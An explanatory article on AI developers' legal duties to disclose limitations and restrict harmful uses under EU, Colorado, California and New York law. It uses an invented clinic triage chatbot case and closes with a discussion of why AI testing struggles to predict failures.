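# Enforcing AI Developers' Duties to Disclose Limitations and Restrict Harmful Uses

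## What are developers' duties to disclose limits and restrict uses?

An AI developer is an organisation that builds an artificial intelligence (AI) model or system and supplies it to others. A duty to disclose limitations requires the developer to tell other people what its system cannot safely do. A duty to restrict harmful uses requires it to keep the system out of settings where it is likely to hurt someone. Makers of drugs, medical implants and cars have had versions of both duties for decades. For AI, the duties are newer and patchier. They come from statutes, such as the European Union's 2024 AI Act; from product liability law, under which injured people sue the makers of defective products; and from developers' contracts with their customers.

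Both duties are hardest to apply to general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT. One such model can write code, summarise a lease or answer a question about chest pain, and other companies build it into products its developer didn't design. A developer that knows its model well can therefore still know very little about the setting in which it causes harm.

### Disclosing and restricting

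Whoever reads a disclosure still decides what to do about it. A customer who learns that a model misreads handwriting may still use it to read handwriting. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute, Brown (2023) warned regulators that making information available does not mean anyone will act on it.

A restriction takes the decision away from the customer, but a developer can impose one only if it has some control over the product. How much control it has depends on how it supplies the model. If customers send queries through an application programming interface (API), the model keeps running under the developer's control, so the developer can block some uses by technical means and monitor others. If the developer hands over the model itself for the customer to retrain, it keeps less knowledge and less control, as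 Brown notes. Developers have the least control when they publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, reads the Act as relaxing some duties for these developers because they have given up direct control over later use. They can still document what the model does badly, but they mostly can't stop strangers from using it for those tasks.

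Developers commonly write restrictions into an acceptable-use policy, the contract terms that list what customers may not do. A statement of intended use can also both disclose limits and restrict uses. The European Commission's online text of *Article 3* of the AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use the developer specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A line in those materials reading "not for medical use" discloses a limit and excludes medical use from the intended purpose, but it does not by itself stop a customer from using the system that way.

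### The clinic chatbot, an invented example

In a hypothetical case, a developer licenses a general-purpose language model to business customers through an API. The developer states in the model's documentation that it has not validated the model for medical triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. A chain of clinics licenses the model and builds a triage chatbot on it that asks patients about their symptoms and advises them to come in at once, book an appointment or wait.

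One evening a 52-year-old woman tells a chatbot that she is exhausted and nauseous and that her jaw aches. She has no chest pain, but she is having a heart attack, with unusual symptoms that doctors know to look for. The chatbot advises her to rest and to call in the morning if she feels no better. She survives with lasting heart damage.

### Who knows what along the supply chain

The clinic case has three parties, and real cases often have more. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes a customer-service chatbot for which one organisation provides the model, another hosts it, and a third adds safety filters and company-specific knowledge. Users then personalise it further by interacting with it. None of these parties necessarily sees or controls what the others do.

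The deployer is the organisation that uses a system in a particular setting, here the clinic chain. EU law calls the developer the "provider". The AI Act's definitions, as reproduced by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, do not count people who use AI for private purposes as deployers, so the patient is simply a user. If a receptionist had typed in the patient's symptoms for her, the patient would have been a bystander, someone who is affected by the result without having operated the system. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2024), a deployer that uses general-purpose AI for a high-risk purpose such as medical diagnosis can become a provider under the Act. The clinic chain may well be in that position, since it built the chatbot.

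Knowledge is uneven along this chain. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), developers know of limitations and failure modes in their models but not how people will use the models. The firms that adapt the models are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they adapt them for the contexts where harm occurs. The final users understand their own purposes best but may never hear of failures that developers or adapting firms have already found.

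In the clinic case, the developer knew that it had not validated its model for triage, but it did not know who the clinic's patients were or what the chatbot would ask them. It could have tested the model on triage cases, asked health-care customers to declare what they were building, or blocked triage requests. The clinic chain knew what the chatbot was for and, if anyone there had read the documentation, knew that this validation was missing. It could have run the chatbot on old patient records before launch, had a nurse review its answers, or bought a different product. Teichmann similarly argues that a hospital can validate a diagnostic tool on its own patients' data, while the model's maker cannot do that for every deployment. The patient knew her symptoms and nothing about the model. She could have called a doctor, but her clinic had given her the chatbot to decide whether she needed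 one.

If the developer knows the model and the deployer knows the setting, an obvious remedy is for them to talk. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why knowledge of risks fails to reach the end of the chain:

- Companies keep it to themselves, most likely for reasons of commercial confidentiality.
- A company may not realise that it has created a risk.
- Some risks arise only when components from different companies interact, and so appear only in use.

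The clinic chatbot could easily pose a risk of that last kind. Suppose the clinic chain had instructed the chatbot to spare patients needless visits, and the model already tended to reassure people. Neither company would have seen the combined effect by examining only its own part.

Deployers also have to report the failures they run into to the developer, who can fix the model. When the developer then changes the model, it has to notify everyone who relies on it. Brown points out that the developer must therefore keep track of who they are, which is hard if people can download the model without telling it. Habits inside companies are another obstacle. In interviews with 27 AI practitioners that Brown cites, the interviewees consistently acknowledged harms but regarded dealing with them as someone else's job.

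Reed and colleagues argue that placing the whole legal burden on one party makes that party liable for things outside its knowledge and control. Companies at the top of the supply chain make a version of this argument that suits them. Salesforce, which sells customisable AI tools, told a US government inquiry that the customer, not Salesforce, knows what risk the affected person runs. That is true, but the developer also knows things that the customer doesn't. And because hundreds of products may be built on a single general-purpose model, a developer that fixes a fault once can save hundreds of deployers from each having to find it.

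In *MacPherson v. Buick*, which Brown discusses, New York's highest court held in 1916 that a car maker could not sell a car without ordinary, simple tests of its component parts, even though the buyer had dealt only with a local dealership. The ruling placed responsibility on the company best able to find the fault. Applied to AI, this reasoning could make the clinic chain responsible as well as the developer, because the chain assembled a product around another company's component, roughly as Buick did.

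Third parties are the easiest people to overlook when disclosing risks, yet they make up many of those harmed by AI systems, according to earlier research reviewed in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026). The paper tests whether one existing disclosure duty reaches them. US securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The paper examines 1,901 AI incidents for which the company involved had filed reports both before and after, and checks whether those reports mentioned that type of risk. In half the incidents, they never did. The reports covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news media. The share of incidents with no mention depends on how finely risks are sorted; when a mention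 of any AI harm counted as a match, 26% still had none. This doesn't prove that the companies broke the rules, which exist for investors, but it suggests that a duty to disclose protects mainly the audience for which lawmakers wrote it.

### Known, foreseeable and unknowable risks

What a developer must disclose or prevent depends heavily on what it knew or should have known. A known limitation is a weakness or failure that the developer is actually aware of, perhaps because its testers recorded that the model misses heart attacks that occur without chest pain. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites cases where manufacturers' internal risk assessments served as evidence of hazards they knew or could have known about.

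A risk is reasonably foreseeable if a careful developer would have anticipated it, even if the actual developer did not. Mukherjee and Chang would hold AI developers to the standard of a prudent expert in the field, so a developer could not excuse itself by showing that it never thought of the problem. A use can be foreseeable even when it is far from what the developer intended. The developer in the clinic case could hardly claim to be surprised that someone tried triage, since its own documentation mentioned triage. The AI Act calls this "reasonably foreseeable misuse". *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) notes that American product law generally limits a maker's responsibility for misuse that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen.

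The European Union's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), exempts a maker from liability for unknowable risks if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Because the standard is objective, a developer that skipped an available test gains nothing from its ignorance. By contrast, a duty to disclose only known limitations discourages testing, because a developer that never tests has nothing to disclose.

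Whether a failure is foreseeable depends on how specifically it is described. *Acting with AI* (2026) observes that no developer can predict which false statement a model will produce in response to a new input. The legal scholar Anat Lior has argued that courts can address this by considering classes of failure, which are foreseeable even when individual failures are not. *Acting with AI* accepts that this approach can establish some duty of care, but objects that it does not settle how to divide fault among several parties.

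The clinic case supports the objection. Both companies could foresee that a language model would sometimes give bad medical advice, but that does little to help a court decide which of them should pay. It seems more useful to ask an intermediate question, whether either company could have foreseen that the chatbot would underestimate the risk of a heart attack in patients without chest pain. That failure is specific enough to test for before launch and to describe in a warning.

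### Rules before harm and liability after it

Regulation applies whether or not anyone has been harmed. It may require a developer to test a system, document its limits or report incidents, and an agency enforces these requirements with orders and fines. Under liability law, an injured person sues, and a court decides whether the defendant must pay.

Fines and lawsuits each leave a gap. The AI Act's fines do not directly compensate the people whom AI systems injure, as Teichmann points out. Lawsuits do, but only for people who know enough to bring them. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) found that people may struggle to prove, or even to recognise, that an AI system harmed them. Disclosure rules can narrow this second gap. If the clinic's patient never learns that the developer had disclaimed the model's use for triage,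 she lacks one of the most useful facts in her case. Breaches of regulation can also help claimants in court. Under the European Union's directive, if a claimant shows that a product violated mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered, the court presumes the product defective unless the maker rebuts the presumption.

Europe has gone further with regulation than with liability. The European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reported renewed calls for such a law in October 2026. The product liability directive, which partly fills this gap, treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Any natural person injured by a defective product, including a bystander, can claim, and a developer cannot exclude this liability by contract.

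In the United States, product liability is largely state law. Many courts follow the categories in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a summary of the field by lawyers and judges. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reprints the Restatement's wording. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. It has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks, and a warning defect, the basis of a failure-to-warn claim, when reasonable instructions or warnings would have done so. In both cases, the omission must also make the product not reasonably safe.

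The first category involves strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, but it would probably not help the clinic's patient, because the model worked as its developer had built it. If the court accepted that a model is a product, her lawyers would look to the other two categories. They could argue that the design was defective because the developer should have made the model decline triage questions or send any patient who asked one to a human. In a claim about warnings, they would have to address the fact that the developer did warn the clinic chain, in technical documentation that the patient had no reason to know existed.

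## What must developers disclose by statute, and to whom?

In the clinic case, the most useful disclosure would have been a warning, before the chatbot's launch, that the model tends to underestimate the risk of a heart attack in patients without chest pain. The European Union, Colorado, California and New York have passed laws that require AI developers to disclose information about their systems. The laws differ in which developers they cover, whether they cover weaknesses the developer has not noticed, and who receives the information.

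As of December 2026, California's law and the EU's rules for general-purpose models are in force. Colorado's and New York's laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's most detailed disclosure rules, for systems the AI Act classifies as high-risk, will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### High-risk systems in the EU

An AI system can be high-risk under the AI Act because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the sensitive uses, in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, including those on medical devices. AI that serves as a safety component of a product covered by these laws is high-risk if the product needs a safety assessment by an outside body.

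The provider, as EU law calls the developer, must supply the deployers of a high-risk system with instructions for use. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, the instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and must include:

- the system's intended purpose;
- the level of accuracy against which the provider has tested and validated the system, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it;
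- any known or foreseeable circumstance that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether in intended use or in reasonably foreseeable misuse;
- when appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people;
- the measures that let humans oversee the system, and the maintenance it needs.

The item on accuracy indirectly requires a provider to test its system, since it must report the accuracy it measured. The item on risks covers circumstances the provider should have foreseen, so a provider cannot leave them out of its instructions because it didn't know about them.

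Such misuse can result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, according to the original text in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024). The provider of a symptom checker for adults would presumably have to consider that a parent might use it for a child with a fever.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The regulation explains that the technical standards companies would use to comply were late and that member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities.

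The same regulation gives existing products an exemption that will outlast the delay. If a provider put a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. What counts is when the first unit of that type and model went on sale, so the provider can keep selling new copies of an old design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption's scope will depend largely on what regulators regard as a significant change, which is hard to judge for software that its developer alters every few weeks.

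Many high-risk systems will begin as ordinary AI systems. A company that changes an ordinary system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider, and the original developer stops being the provider of that system. The July 2026 regulation spelled out the original developer's remaining duties. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 25*, the developer must inform the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes", hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, and give targeted access for testing. These duties don't apply if the developer has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

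Under the two articles, the new provider must write instructions that cover foreseeable risks, but the developer, who understands the underlying system best, only has to pass on the limitations it already knows. Access for testing partly makes up for this if the new provider has the skill and money to use it.

Under another paragraph of Article 25, a developer that supplies a model as a component of a high-risk system and the provider of that system must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

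Legislators set the purpose of these agreements but left the contents to the companies, which may have unequal bargaining power. A regional chain of clinics, for example, will struggle to get test results from a developer with millions of customers. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, adds that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles the Act assigns. Legislators also postponed the part of the Act that contains all of Article 25, so even the duty to pass on known failures starts only in 2027 or 2028.

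### General-purpose models in the EU

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the July 2026 regulation did not suspend them (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, 2026). Under the European Commission's text of *Article 53*, a developer that puts such a model on the EU market must prepare two sets of documents and keep them up to date.

One set of documentation is for companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. It must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties under the EU AI Act. The other set goes, on request, to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The public receives only a summary of the content the developer used to train the model.

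The documentation for regulators includes evaluation results. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the documentation for companies that build on the model: its intended tasks, the kinds of systems it can be integrated into, the acceptable-use policy, the release date, the architecture, the input and output formats, the licence, and information about the training and testing data. The list does not include error rates or known failures.

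A developer could therefore complete every item in Annex XII without mentioning that its model misses certain heart attacks. It would still have to meet the general standard in Article 53, and if its own evaluation had revealed the problem, it would find it hard to argue that a clinic chain had a good understanding of the model's limitations without being told. But many developers will probably work from the concrete checklist in Annex XII, because the general standard is vague and Article 53 also protects trade secrets and confidential business information.

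A developer need not prepare either set of documents if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the model's weights, architecture and usage information, unless the model poses systemic risk. Companies that fine-tune an existing model, meaning they train it further on their own data, are usually exempt too. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that they become providers of a general-purpose model only in exceptional cases.

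Developers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", have further duties, which are reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. Systemic risk roughly means risk that comes from a model's high-impact capabilities and can spread widely through the products built on it. These developers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

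Harm to a single patient can count as a serious incident, because the Act's definition includes any malfunction that leads directly or indirectly to serious harm to a person's health. The Commission has published a template to keep incident reports consistent, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

Article 55 does more than the other rules to stop a developer from choosing not to learn about its model's problems, because it requires the developer to look for them. But it does not require the developer to share its findings with businesses that use the model. A hospital using the model would benefit only indirectly, if the developer fixed the fault, told its customers under Article 53, or had to act because the AI Office intervened.

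Until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard, a developer can rely on a code of practice to show that it complies with Articles 53 and 55. A developer that does not follow an approved code has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The July 2026 regulation describes these codes as having "limited legal effect". Unlike a harmonised standard, a code does not give developers that follow it a legal presumption of compliance, so a developer that documents its model exactly as the code recommends could still be found to have disclosed too little.

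### Colorado: from foreseeable limitations to known ones

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. ZwillGen's *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026) describes the original as a model for comprehensive, risk-based AI regulation in the United States. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and it governs decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

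The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) concerns automated technology that materially influences a "consequential decision" about a person, such as whether she gets a job, a home, a loan, insurance or health care. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome. From January, a developer of such technology must give each deployer:

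- a general statement of the intended uses and of "known harmful or inappropriate uses";
- the system's known limitations, including known risks and the circumstances in which nobody should use it;
- the categories of data used in training, as far as the developer knows them;
- instructions for appropriate use, monitoring and human review;
- the information that the deployer needs for its own notices to consumers.

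The developer must also notify deployers within a reasonable time of material updates and of changes to the system's intended use or limitations. Public release notes are sufficient if the developer tells each deployer directly that it has published them. The rule is practical because a hiring tool may change considerably after an employer tests it.

A developer owes these disclosures only for uses for which it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the system. If a customer uses the system for some other consequential decision, the developer owes the customer no documentation, even if it knows about the use and the danger. A company that designed or marketed a component for consequential decisions also counts as a developer, unless another company built the component into a decision-making system without the first company's actual knowledge. According to ZwillGen, most general-purpose chatbots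 will fall outside the act if their developers forbid using them for such decisions.

In most cases, only the deployer receives the information. A person who has suffered an adverse decision can ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the kinds of personal data it used, but she has no right to the list of limitations. If she asks for a human to reconsider the decision, the reviewer must have access to information about the system's material limitations, so the disclosure may help her even if she never sees it.

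The repealed law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), required developers to disclose "known or reasonably foreseeable limitations". It already limited the disclosure of harmful uses to known ones, as its replacement does. But it also required developers to describe how they had evaluated a system's performance before release, and to publish a statement about their high-risk systems and how they managed the risk of discrimination.

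The 2024 version would also have required a developer to notify the state's attorney general and all known deployers of foreseeable risks. The developer would have had 90 days to do so after discovering through its own testing that a system had probably caused unlawful discrimination, or after receiving a credible report of this from a deployer. The replacement drops this requirement. This matters less for physical injuries, because the duty covered only discrimination, and it too applied only after the developer learned of a problem.

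The change from "reasonably foreseeable" to "known" matters more. For example, one company that sells software for scoring job applications might test its product and find that it gives unfairly low scores to people with long career breaks. A second company might never test for this, although any careful developer of hiring software would have thought of it. The 2024 law would have required both companies to disclose the weakness, but the 2026 law requires only the first to do so. An employer that compares the two sets of documents will see a flaw only in the first product, and may well buy the second.

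Under the old requirement to describe evaluations, the second company would have had to explain how it had checked its product, and a vague answer would have been a warning. Without that explanation, an employer cannot tell whether the list of limitations is empty because the product is good or because the developer did not look for problems.

The act also does not define "known", so it is unclear whether a company knows of a limitation that one tester recorded in a bug report no manager opened. The act sets a stricter test for updates, which are material if the developer "knows or reasonably should know" that they are likely to affect the system's performance. Because the clause on limitations lacks the words "reasonably should know", a court would probably conclude that it covers only what the developer actually knew. The attorney general can clarify the act by adopting rules.

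There are reasons to prefer the narrower test, which requires developers to disclose only the limitations they know about. A developer that must disclose every foreseeable limitation has an incentive to list everything that could conceivably go wrong, and a deployer may then miss the few items that matter. A small company can also list what it knows more easily than it can work out what a careful competitor would have anticipated.

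Foreseeability still matters in Colorado law, because the act leaves product liability intact and complying with the act is not a defense to other legal claims. But a lawsuit over a foreseeable danger usually follows an injury, and the employer or clinic needed the information earlier, when it was choosing what to buy.

### Frontier models in California and New York

California and New York regulate a much smaller group of companies. California's *SB 53*, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. "Large" frontier developers, with annual revenues above $500 million, have additional duties.

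The law mainly addresses catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a specified kind, such as a biological weapons attack. A model that gives thousands of people slightly bad medical advice does not pose a catastrophic risk under this definition, however many of them it harms.

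Disclosure duties arise mainly when a company releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, at which point it must publish a transparency report. According to ZwillGen, the report covers the model's release date, supported languages, forms of output and intended uses, and a way to contact the developer. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* also lists restrictions on use and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments. The duty to provide these summaries falls on large developers.

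Large developers must also publish a framework that explains how they identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them.

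Anyone can read a transparency report, so it has a wider audience than any document required by the EU's Article 13 or by Colorado. A reporter, a competitor or an injured patient's lawyer can compare what the developer published with what it told its customers. But the report doesn't have to include known limitations, so a developer can publish a complete one without mentioning any ordinary weakness of its model. The closest required items are intended uses and restrictions. A restriction on medical use, for example, suggests that the developer sees a danger there, without identifying the danger.

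New York passed a similar law in two stages. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature would amend it. On 27 March 2026 she signed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which repeals that version and replaces it with a new text that takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that legislators replaced much of the original wording with California's and adopted California's definition of the models covered. They had earlier planned to include only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

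Developers will therefore have much the same duties in New York as in California: a published framework, transparency reports and incident reports. The clearest difference is that New York requires faster incident reporting, within 72 hours. The final act does not require the third-party audits that appeared in earlier drafts. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*.

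Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces the compromise terms on which Hochul agreed to sign the act. Under those terms, if an unaffiliated company has modified a frontier model, the developer's incident report may describe the limits of what the developer knows about the incident. This seems sensible because the developer still has to report, and the regulator learns what is missing and can ask the company that modified the model.

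### The clinic chatbot under each law

Suppose the developer's testers had noticed, before the clinic chain licensed the model, that it underestimated heart attacks without chest pain. In the EU, the clinic chain would have a good claim to that information today. It was building an AI system on a general-purpose model, so Article 53 required the developer to give it a good understanding of the model's limitations. The developer's statement that it had not validated the model for triage would hardly provide this, because the statement describes a gap in testing and conceals what the testers found.

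If the testers had never looked, the same statement might well be enough. It would be accurate, and Article 53 does not expressly require the developer of an ordinary general-purpose model to test it for every task a customer might have in mind.

The high-risk rules would require more disclosure, but they would apply later. The clinic chain would probably be both provider and deployer of the chatbot, so under Article 13 it would be writing instructions for its own staff. Those instructions would have to state the chatbot's measured accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Women are more likely than men to have a heart attack without chest pain, so a test that reported results for women and men separately might have exposed the problem before any patient used the chatbot.

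These rules would apply from December 2027 if the chatbot were high-risk only under Annex III, which includes emergency patient triage, and from August 2028 if it were a medical device that needed an outside assessment. A chatbot launched in 2026 could remain exempt until its design changed significantly. Once the rules applied, Article 25 would entitle the chain to the developer's help. If the developer counted as the original provider of a system, that help would include information about known failures, unless the developer had ruled out high-risk uses altogether. If the developer had supplied only a model, the chain would have to secure that information in the written agreement.

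Colorado's new law would not require the developer to give the clinic chain any documentation. The law exempts health-care providers covered by HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, and their "business associates", the companies that handle patient data for them. HIPAA covers most clinics, and a developer whose model processes patients' descriptions of their symptoms would probably be a business associate. The exemption covers only health-care providers that operate from a location in Colorado, so a telehealth company in another state could not use it. Even where the exemption did not apply, the developer would owe documentation only if it had marketed or licensed the model for such decisions, which it had not.

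The exemption does not cover employment. If the clinic chain used AI to choose among applicants for a nursing job, the supplier of a tool sold for that purpose would have to disclose the tool's known limitations. For triage, the chain would have to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies, but the notice would not have to explain the chatbot's limitations.

California's law would apply if the developer's model were powerful enough to be a frontier model. The clinic chain could then read the model's intended uses and restrictions on the developer's website. If those excluded medical triage, a careful buyer would have had another reason not to use the model for triage, but the developer's documentation already contained a similar statement. A frontier developer could publish everything California requires without mentioning heart attacks, and the same will be true in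 New York from January 2027.

Only Article 55 would clearly require the developer to report the injury, and only if the model posed systemic risk and the developer knew of the case. The report would go to the AI Office. Under California's and New York's laws, harm to one patient from bad advice would not normally count as a critical safety incident.

| Law | Who must disclose, and when | What they must disclose | To whom | From when | Useful to the clinic chain? |
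|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Provider of a high-risk system, when supplying it | Tested accuracy; known or foreseeable risks, including from foreseeable misuse | Deployers | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | Yes, but the chain would have to produce the information itself |
| EU AI Act, Article 25 | Original developer, when another company makes its system high-risk; model suppliers, by written agreement | Known limitations and failure modes; for model suppliers, whatever the new provider needs to comply | The new provider | Same dates as Article 13 | Yes, if the developer knew of the weakness and had not ruled out high-risk uses |
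| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Developer of a general-purpose model, when putting it on the market | Enough for a good understanding of capabilities and limitations | Companies building on the model; regulators can request evaluation results | 2 August 2025 | Probably, if the developer knew of the weakness |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a model with systemic risk, after a serious incident | The incident and possible corrective measures | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025 | No, the report follows the injury and goes to regulators |
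| Colorado SB 24-205 (repealed) | Developer of a high-risk system, when supplying it and after discovering discrimination | Known or reasonably foreseeable limitations; how it evaluated the system; discrimination risks | Deployers, the public and the attorney general | Never took effect | No |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developer of a system marketed or licensed for consequential decisions, when supplying or updating it | Known limitations, known harmful uses, circumstances in which nobody should use it, material updates | Deployers | 1 January 2027 | No, because of the health-care exemption and the limit to marketed uses |
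| California SB 53 | Frontier developer, when releasing a model and after a critical safety incident | Intended uses and restrictions; incidents; for large developers, catastrophic-risk assessments | The public; incidents to the Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 | Barely, as it might repeat that the model is not for triage |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developer, on much the same occasions as in California | Much the same as in California, with incident reports due in 72 hours | The public; incidents to a new state office | 1 January 2027 | Barely, for the same reason |

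## Why is it hard to predict where an AI system will do harm?

Most disclosure duties in these statutes cover limitations that a developer knows about or should have foreseen. Such a duty could have protected the clinic's patient only if someone could have found the chatbot's weakness before she did. To find it, the developer or the clinic chain would have had to look for a failure affecting one group of patients, in a system whose behaviour varies and whose mistakes are often unlike a person's.

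### Too many uses to test

A company that sells software for reading chest X-rays can collect X-rays and test the software on them. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot collect test cases for every use, because customers keep finding new ones. Even specialised systems end up being used for jobs they were not built to do. In *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026), the AI researcher Sunayana Rane gives the example of a tool trained to help with bail decisions that its makers later sold for use in sentencing.

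Running more tests helps less than one might expect. Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of its uses, and the developer runs n independent tests. The chance that every test comes out clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

A developer that runs 10,000 tests without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.03%, or 30 failures in 100,000 uses. Statisticians call this result the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

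But suppose only 100 of those tests involved patients having a heart attack without chest pain. For these patients the bound is 3/100, or 3%, so the developer's perfect record is compatible with up to 3,000 failures in 100,000 conversations with them.

That is a worst case, and the true rate may be zero. Still, a system with a serious weakness can easily pass a small test. If the chatbot failed 1% of these patients, it would have a 37% chance of getting through 100 tests without a mistake. To lower the bound for this group to 0.03%, the developer would need 10,000 tests without a mistake, and another 10,000 for the next group.

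The calculation assumes that:

- the tests are independent, so ten rewordings of one patient's story do not count as ten tests;
- the test cases are a random sample of real use in that setting;
- whoever grades the answers notices every failure;
- patients use the system that the developer tested, with the same version, instructions and safeguards.

If any of these assumptions is wrong, the true failure rate can be higher than the bound. The bound can also be too high, because it ignores the 9,900 tests on other patients. If a model that handles ordinary heart attacks well usually handles unusual ones well too, the developer could justify a lower figure. Researchers can measure how well success on one question predicts success on a similar one.

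### The same error in different settings

A tester who sees only a medical chatbot's reply cannot tell whether it is a mistake, because that depends on the patient. Advice to rest and call in the morning is reasonable for most people who feel tired and nauseous, but it could be dangerous for someone whose jaw also aches, because together these can be symptoms of a heart attack. The harm a mistake does also depends on who reads the reply and what happens next. A cardiologist trying out the chatbot would notice that it had ignored the aching jaw. If a nurse reviewed each conversation within minutes, the patient would get a phone call and probably an ambulance.

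How well an AI system performs can depend on the setting, as lawyers have learned. According to research that Rane cites, OpenAI's GPT-4 passed the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. In the New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge sanctioned lawyers in 2023 over a brief that cited six court opinions ChatGPT had invented. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) explain in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* that the lawyers had wanted authority for the claim that an airline's bankruptcy paused the two-year limit on a passenger's lawsuit. The point was unsettled, and a model had little precedent to draw on, whereas most exam questions have known answers.

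The lawyers may have used an older model than GPT-4, so this is not a controlled comparison. But the problem continued after that generation of models. Restrepo and colleagues list similar incidents in Australia and Canada, and a US federal appeals court dealt with another in 2026. The damage also depended on the setting. An invented case in a lawyer's private notes wastes the lawyer's time, but in a court filing it can lead to sanctions and harm the client.

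### Small changes in the question

Researchers at Google measured how much models' answers vary when a question changes only slightly. For *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), they wrote 136 groups of four simple questions. One asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions in each group test the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. The researchers put all 544 questions to 18 models six times each, without outside tools or a customer's instructions.

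The researchers scored the models in several ways. The usual score is the share of questions that a model answers correctly on a single try. A stricter score is the share of four-question groups in which a model answers every question correctly on all four tries. The most lenient score counts a group if at least one of the 16 answers is correct.

| Model | Correct on a single try | At least one of 16 correct | All 16 correct |
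|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 98.5% | 25.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is less than seven percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but 29 points behind when every answer has to be right. A customer who sees only the first figure will underestimate the difference between the two products. Even the perfect scores in the lenient column are uncertain, because they are based on only 136 groups. Kelly and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 97.3% to 100%.

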